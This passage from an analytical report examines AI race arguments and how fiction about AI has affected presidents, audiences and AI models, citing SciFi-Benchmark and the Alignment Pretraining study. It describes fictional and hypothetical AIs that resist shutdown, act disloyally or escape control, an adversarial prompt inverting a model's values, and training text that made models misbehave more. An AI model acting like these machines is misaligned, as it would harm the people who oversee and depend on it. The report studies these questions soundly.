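If they stop, their own AI can do no harm, but a rival may take the lead and build one that is equally likely to cause the catastrophe. Even if the rival's AI stays under control, its victory costs them something, say 100. Let *r* be the chance that stopping gives the rival the lead. The expected loss from stopping is

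*r* × (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100) = 370*r*.

Stopping is better when 370*r* is less than 300, which means when *r* is below about 81%.

If the officials think an enemy's victory would be as bad as the catastrophe, the 100 becomes 1,000, the expected loss from stopping becomes 1,000*r*, and stopping is better only when *r* is below 30%. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning about this attitude from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

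| Chance that stopping gives the rival the lead | Expected loss from continuing | Expected loss from stopping, if the rival's victory costs 100 | Expected loss from stopping, if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 37 | 100 |
| 50% | 300 | 185 | 500 |
| 100% | 300 | 370 | 1,000 |

When the rival is certain to take over, continuing is better in both cases. The chance of catastrophe is the same whoever builds the AI, and stopping adds the chance of defeat. Supporters of racing are right that a country can't make the world safe merely by withdrawing. But their argument needs *r* to be high, which is true only if the rival exists, is close enough to take advantage of the pause, and is unwilling to join it.

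The calculation understates the risk of racing because it leaves out any danger from the rival's AI to a country that stays ahead. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent is behind but still developing an AI that it suspects of disloyalty, so the Americans face that danger even while they are winning.

### The real race

Officials can also raise *r* by talking about a race, because a country that hears it is in one may start racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race, as well as a race itself, could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely.

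Ó hÉigeartaigh has since questioned whether the race to superintelligence exists. In a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Talk of such a race is common in Washington. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

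Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. The American government hasn't consistently behaved like a competitor either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions and allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which Rendall and colleagues compare with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

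This is reasonable evidence that China has not openly committed itself to a race, and weaker evidence against a hidden laboratory like Yunna's, which would show no outward signs. But an official who takes China's silence as a sign of secrecy will believe in the race whatever China does. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is also about what China wants, and a country could come close to building a superintelligence just by trying to sell better products.

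Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing largely avoids this dispute, because it requires only that China could catch up. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 he urged the United States to compete hard for a lead, partly so that it could "cash in" some of that lead for safety. A large lead lets a country stop to fix a dangerous AI, which it may feel unable to do if it is barely ahead. Such a lead could also let Washington oversee the creation of an international safety system.

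In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, something close to this plan works. OpenBrain uses its lead to build a safer model and then regains the lead. But China considers war, and a small committee ends up controlling the world's most powerful technology. Rendall and colleagues object to the plan on both grounds. They think Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack first and would then accept American terms, and they point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. They also doubt that an administration intent on dominance would give up its lead for safety. The scenario supports this doubt, because the committee agrees to slow down only after a leak and a public outcry, and by a margin of two votes.

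*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025), compares a national racing project of this kind with three alternatives. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes humanity is on course for catastrophe and favors an internationally agreed halt.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the means to halt AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
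| An American national project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Leave development mostly to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, and readers who think AI will be easy to control would change the first column. A halt does well partly because the table rates its risks only after countries have agreed to it. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, and *AI 2027* shows how two frightened governments might fail to agree on a treaty even when their engineers think they could verify one. Racing at least has the advantage that one country can begin it alone.

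Barnett and Scher also list questions an American project would have to answer, including how to measure its lead. Rendall and colleagues explain that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The Oversight Committee hears that China is two months behind, but by then the Americans have caught China's last spy in OpenBrain, and China has moved its own work into a sealed site. A real committee should ask how old such an estimate is and who made it, particularly whether it came from the company that wants to continue.

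## What these stories have done to officials, audiences and AI models

The members of a real committee deciding what to do with a captured AI would have seen *The Terminator*, and the AI's training text would probably have included thousands of pages about it. Many people say that such stories influenced them or someone they worked for. It is much harder to show that anyone would have decided differently without the stories, because nobody can observe what a president who saw a film would have done without seeing it. The effect on AI models is easier to study, since researchers can train two copies of a model on different texts and compare them.

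### President Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer, which then nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the following night. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* collects the memories of people involved, including Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers. Lasker had known the Reagans since he was a child and arranged the screening through the First Lady's office.

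According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan put down his notes at a White House meeting on 8 June and retold the plot to officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Kaplan says the question led to fifteen months of studies and meetings, which ended in September 1984 when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government communications and computers.

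Reagan very probably did ask the question. A *New York Times* article quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016) drew on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, and Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the screening, also remembers that Reagan later mentioned the film to members of Congress. Reagan's diary entry for that day, in the Reagan Foundation's *Diary Entry*, doesn't mention the film. It covers a meeting with congressional leaders about a summit and arms talks, a senator's enthusiasm for laser defenses and a visit from a basketball team. The entry is short, so the omission is only slight evidence that the film was not uppermost in his mind.

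The link between the question and the directive is less certain. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft with a covering note, shows that a National Security Council staff member had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question. The note, dated 7 September, says that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

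The timing fits Kaplan's account, and one would expect officials to add computers after a president had asked about hackers. But neither the draft nor the note mentions the film. Officials revising a six-year-old telecommunications policy might have added computers anyway, since more and more computers were using telephone lines. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the final directive, gives advances in microelectronics as its reason. It doesn't mention the film either, though a presidential directive would be unlikely to credit a film even if one had prompted it.

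Some people in the government already knew the answer to Reagan's question. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. Latham quickly confirmed the danger and later took charge of drafting the directive. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years and also advised the writers of *WarGames*. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware's warning finally reached the department through a film the President happened to watch.

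The film therefore probably gave Latham and others a chance to act on something they already believed. They might have found another within a year or two, since rewriting the 1977 directive was a routine occasion to raise the subject.

Congress had also started working on computer crime before *WarGames* came out. A House subcommittee held a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984), and Congress had been examining the problem for about a decade. Lawmakers later watched clips of the film at hearings on the need for a law against hacking, and Congress passed one in 1984, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). The film and the press coverage that followed may have made the law easier to pass.

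All these measures respond to the film's teenage hacker and largely ignore its AI, even though this is the best-documented case of an AI film affecting government policy. The directive doesn't deal with machines that act on their own or with who controls nuclear weapons, although Lasker says the film's message was to keep humans in the loop. General James Hartinger, who commanded the real base, told the writers he agreed, because the Pentagon kept urging him to remove people to speed up decisions. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the filmmakers, believes the film led both superpowers to take systems offline and put more people in charge, but he offers no evidence. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, though he thinks this one strengthened Reagan's wish to get rid of the weapons.

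### President Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

Most of the evidence about how this fiction affected President Biden comes from one remark by Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* that the two men watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, the film about a rogue AI called the Entity, one weekend at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" him to sign it.

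Reed assumed in his remark that Biden was already concerned about AI, and Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings that would explain why. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In June, before the film came out, he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

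Boak and O'Brien trace the order's provisions on labeling AI-generated content to Biden's alarm at false images and sounds. The Entity also falsifies digital records, so the film and the demonstrations would have pushed him in the same direction. Nobody could now separate their effects. The requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government relates more closely to the fear of a rogue machine, but nobody quoted in the article connects it with the film.

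Reed's remark is good evidence that Biden saw the film and found it worrying. But Reed made it while the White House was introducing the order to the press, when an anecdote about Tom Cruise was likely to attract attention. It isn't evidence that the order would have been different if Biden had not seen the film.

### Vice President Vance and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* a few weeks before Douthat interviewed him about AI for the *New York Times* on 15 May 2025 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later, Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance mentioned that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because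 China might not pause too.

Some people who wanted officials to take the scenario seriously thought it had failed, since Vance had immediately brought up the arms race. Others were encouraged that a vice president had discussed a pause at all without dismissing it.

Vance's answer could have come from *AI 2027*, where opponents of a slowdown tell the Oversight Committee much the same thing about China, or equally from Washington, where officials had been talking about competition with China for more than a decade. The interview shows only that a senior official had read the scenario and was unsure what to do. It doesn't show that he changed his mind, and he isn't known to have made any decision differently because of the scenario. An official who wanted to race could also finish *AI 2027* more convinced that the first country to build a superintelligence would rule the world.

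### Executives who read the same books

Two writers argued in 2026 that science fiction has had too much influence on company leaders, who also make decisions about advanced AI. One is the historian Jill Lepore, in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. Her term "artificial state" refers to the digital systems that governments and companies use to automate and eventually control public discourse. She told the journalist Chris Hedges in an interview that the book is a long history of fantasies of rule by machine and isn't specifically about AI.

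Lepore notes that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman speak fondly of the science fiction they read as boys, and that Jeff Bezos built his high school graduation speech around *Star Trek*. She thinks they draw on a narrow range of books and misread them. She says they read H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as if it were a manual for conquering planets. Wells was a socialist and an anti-imperialist, and she sees his fiction as propaganda for both causes.

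If Lepore is right, a cautionary tale can encourage what its author meant to discourage. Her evidence for what the men read is stronger than her evidence for how it affected them. Millions of boys read Isaac Asimov and went on to ordinary jobs, and a rich man asked about his childhood reading may name the books that suit his current business. She also traces Musk's ideas to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted engineers to replace politicians and which Musk's grandfather led in Canada. That history may support her account, but it also offers a rival explanation, since family or politics could have led to the same ambitions without any novels.

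Ed Finn, who directs a center for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, takes up Lepore's argument in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He asks why Altman referred to the film *Her* when he introduced a new version of ChatGPT, and why AI researchers joke nervously about building Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also sees a contradiction in executives saying both that AI is extremely dangerous and that they must build it as fast as possible. Those claims can be consistent. Kittridge in *Dead Reckoning* could say the same about the Entity, because he thinks somebody worse will get it otherwise. Finn's stronger point is that such AI only seems inevitable because people keep making choices that bring it closer.

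Stories may have more influence when people don't recognize them as stories. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes novels and films from "sociotechnical fictions", which are imagined technologies that circulate within science and business and gain authority from them. An official who sees *Dead Reckoning* knows it is fiction but may take a company's forecast of its next model as a finding. The paper's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure anyone's beliefs, but it suggests that a committee should be at least as careful with a company's predictions as with a thriller.

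### What films do to audiences

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films affect public opinion in a 2018 paper, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*. They surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They asked respondents which films about frightening armed machines they had seen, and reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking about the weapons. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons, and the connection was stronger among those who had been reminded.

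Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the reminder, but they could not control who had watched *The Terminator* years earlier. People who already distrust military robots may enjoy films that portray such robots as dangerous, and fans of these films may differ from other people in age or politics. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a reminder can bring out an opinion among people who know the films well, but weaker evidence that watching the films caused that opinion.

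In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but a two-hour film that makes the audience care about a character may affect people differently from a headline they read in a few seconds.

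No one seems to have published an experiment on the choice that officials face in this plot. A researcher could show one group *D.A.R.Y.L.*, another *Dead Reckoning* and a third a film without any AI, then ask everyone whether a government should study, use, shelter or erase a machine it had just seized. Asking again a month later would show whether the films' effect lasts, since viewers may change their minds before Congress considers a bill.

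Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people do. Finn cites a study in which people decided whether to launch simulated drone strikes. They were likely to change their decisions when an AI disagreed with them about whether the target was an enemy or a civilian. They deferred to the AI even though some of them had presumably seen films about machines that kill the wrong people.

### SciFi-Benchmark

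AI developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including many stories and discussions about AI. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested whether a modern model would approve of what fictional machines do. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical decision, recall each decision, and invent better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 works, most of them fiction.

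The test itself was much smaller, with 51 questions from six works, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*, and 264 possible answers. Three people judged which answers were acceptable, and the main results cover the 189 answers they all agreed on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers, either without rules or with a list of rules that the researchers call a constitution. In a second, adversarial version, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

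| Who decides, and by what rules | Agreement with the human judges | Agreement in the adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the original works | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by Gemini | 95.8% | 45.0% |
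| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The highest score in the ordinary version, 95.8%, belongs to an amended form of laws that Asimov wrote in the 1940s. In their summary, Sermanet and colleagues attribute it to constitutions generated from science fiction. The long generated list is much better at resisting the adversarial instruction, but at about 300,000 characters it is roughly as long as a short novel, and a robot's owner is unlikely to check it carefully. Some of the improvement over Gemini without rules may also come from an easier question, because with a constitution the model only had to determine whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it was desirable.

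Gemini's agreement with people is good evidence that stories about murderous computers had not taught it that murder is acceptable, but weak evidence of how it would behave. Gemini was only grading answers, which a hostile AI could do just as well. Many of the questions were also easy, such as whether a defense computer should launch a nuclear strike on major cities.

Sermanet and colleagues admit several of these limits. The model recalled the works from memory and sometimes got them wrong. Its version of Skynet attacks in order to preserve life on Earth, whereas the film's Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. Three judges are also too few to represent human values. But they go beyond their results in suggesting that general intelligence naturally brings common sense, so that an AI told to make paperclips is unlikely to destroy humanity by taking the instruction too literally. An AI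 could understand that people didn't want this and do it anyway.

### Whether stories make models behave worse

Finn argues that what AI becomes depends partly on stories about what it might be. He points out that models readily take on different characters when a user sets a scene. This shows that a story in the user's instructions can affect a model's behavior for the length of a conversation, but his larger claim, about stories in the training text, needs a different kind of test.

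In *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models on text containing different amounts of discussion of AI behavior. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding documents about AIs that misbehave made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the measured rate of misbehavior from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

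This is the best evidence of influence in any of the three groups, because the researchers controlled what each model learned from. But it doesn't show that novels have the same effect. The researchers used synthetic documents written for the experiment, and far more of them than a model would ordinarily encounter. A large commercial model also learns from news reports, safety research and millions of ordinary conversations, so Colossus may have little effect on it. The result suggests that for developers worried about these stories, adding better ones would be easier than removing them.

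According to Finn, Anthropic tried something similar when it began training some models on speculative stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. Such stories could teach a model how to behave when no rule quite applies, which is difficult to do with a list of rules like Asimov's. But they would also teach the model what its makers hope to see, so its good behavior in tests would be open to the same doubt as that of the prototypes in *Golem XIV*.

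A story in which an AI accepts being switched off would be especially useful to a government that might need to switch one off. Most works in this report would be poor training material for that purpose because their machines fight to survive. *Red Heart* is a rare exception because its AI, Yunna, is corrigible.

### The author chose the ending

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to people citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of real AI, which he called generalizing from fictional evidence. As with Webmind's kindness, a writer chose how the machines in these films behave, so the films aren't evidence of how often real machines would behave that way. He also thought that a film can distort people's thinking even when they know it is invented, because they still start from its picture of the future and adjust from there.

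To illustrate the first part of the objection, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a captured AI is hostile, and then reads ten novels in which such an AI kills people. If the novelists would have written the same books whether or not real AIs were dangerous, the official's estimate should stay at 20%. Ten novels about kind machines like Webmind shouldn't change it either.

Sermanet and colleagues warn that science fiction has to be interesting enough for people to pay for it, which may draw attention away from more mundane dangers. They had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions by machines in 783 works. Misread instructions accounted for 14.8% and self-preservation for 5.1%. Officials can't treat these figures as the odds of real failures, because they reflect what writers find useful in a story and rely on a language model's memory of the works.

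A story can still help a committee by showing that a course of action exists or that a plan has a gap, which officials can then check for themselves. A reader of *Watch* who notices that Colonel Hume never asks what a failed attack would do to a friendly AI can ask a real colonel that question, even though the novel can't show whether an emergent AI would be friendly. A committee could also use the idea in *AI 2027* of running a few weeks of tests first.

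Military planners already use fiction in this way. According to New America, the US Marines were using science fiction in 2018 to imagine future wars, the Army Cyber Institute was modeling threats in graphic novels, and military academies were teaching the thriller *Ghost Fleet*. These examples show that officers find stories useful, but not that the stories improved their plans. Writers also tend to leave out a temporary shutdown because it would make the middle of the story dull, so officials who rely on novels for their list of options could easily miss it.

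Reagan's two encounters with science fiction in 1983 show how much a story's effect can depend on whether an official checks it with experts. After seeing *WarGames*, he asked a general whether the plot was possible, and the general found someone who knew the answer. Earlier that year, he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, in a speech that borrowed language from a council led by the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. New America says he consulted his own experts little or not at all. Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were among those who thought the shield technically impossible, and the government spent billions of dollars on it but intercepted very few missiles.
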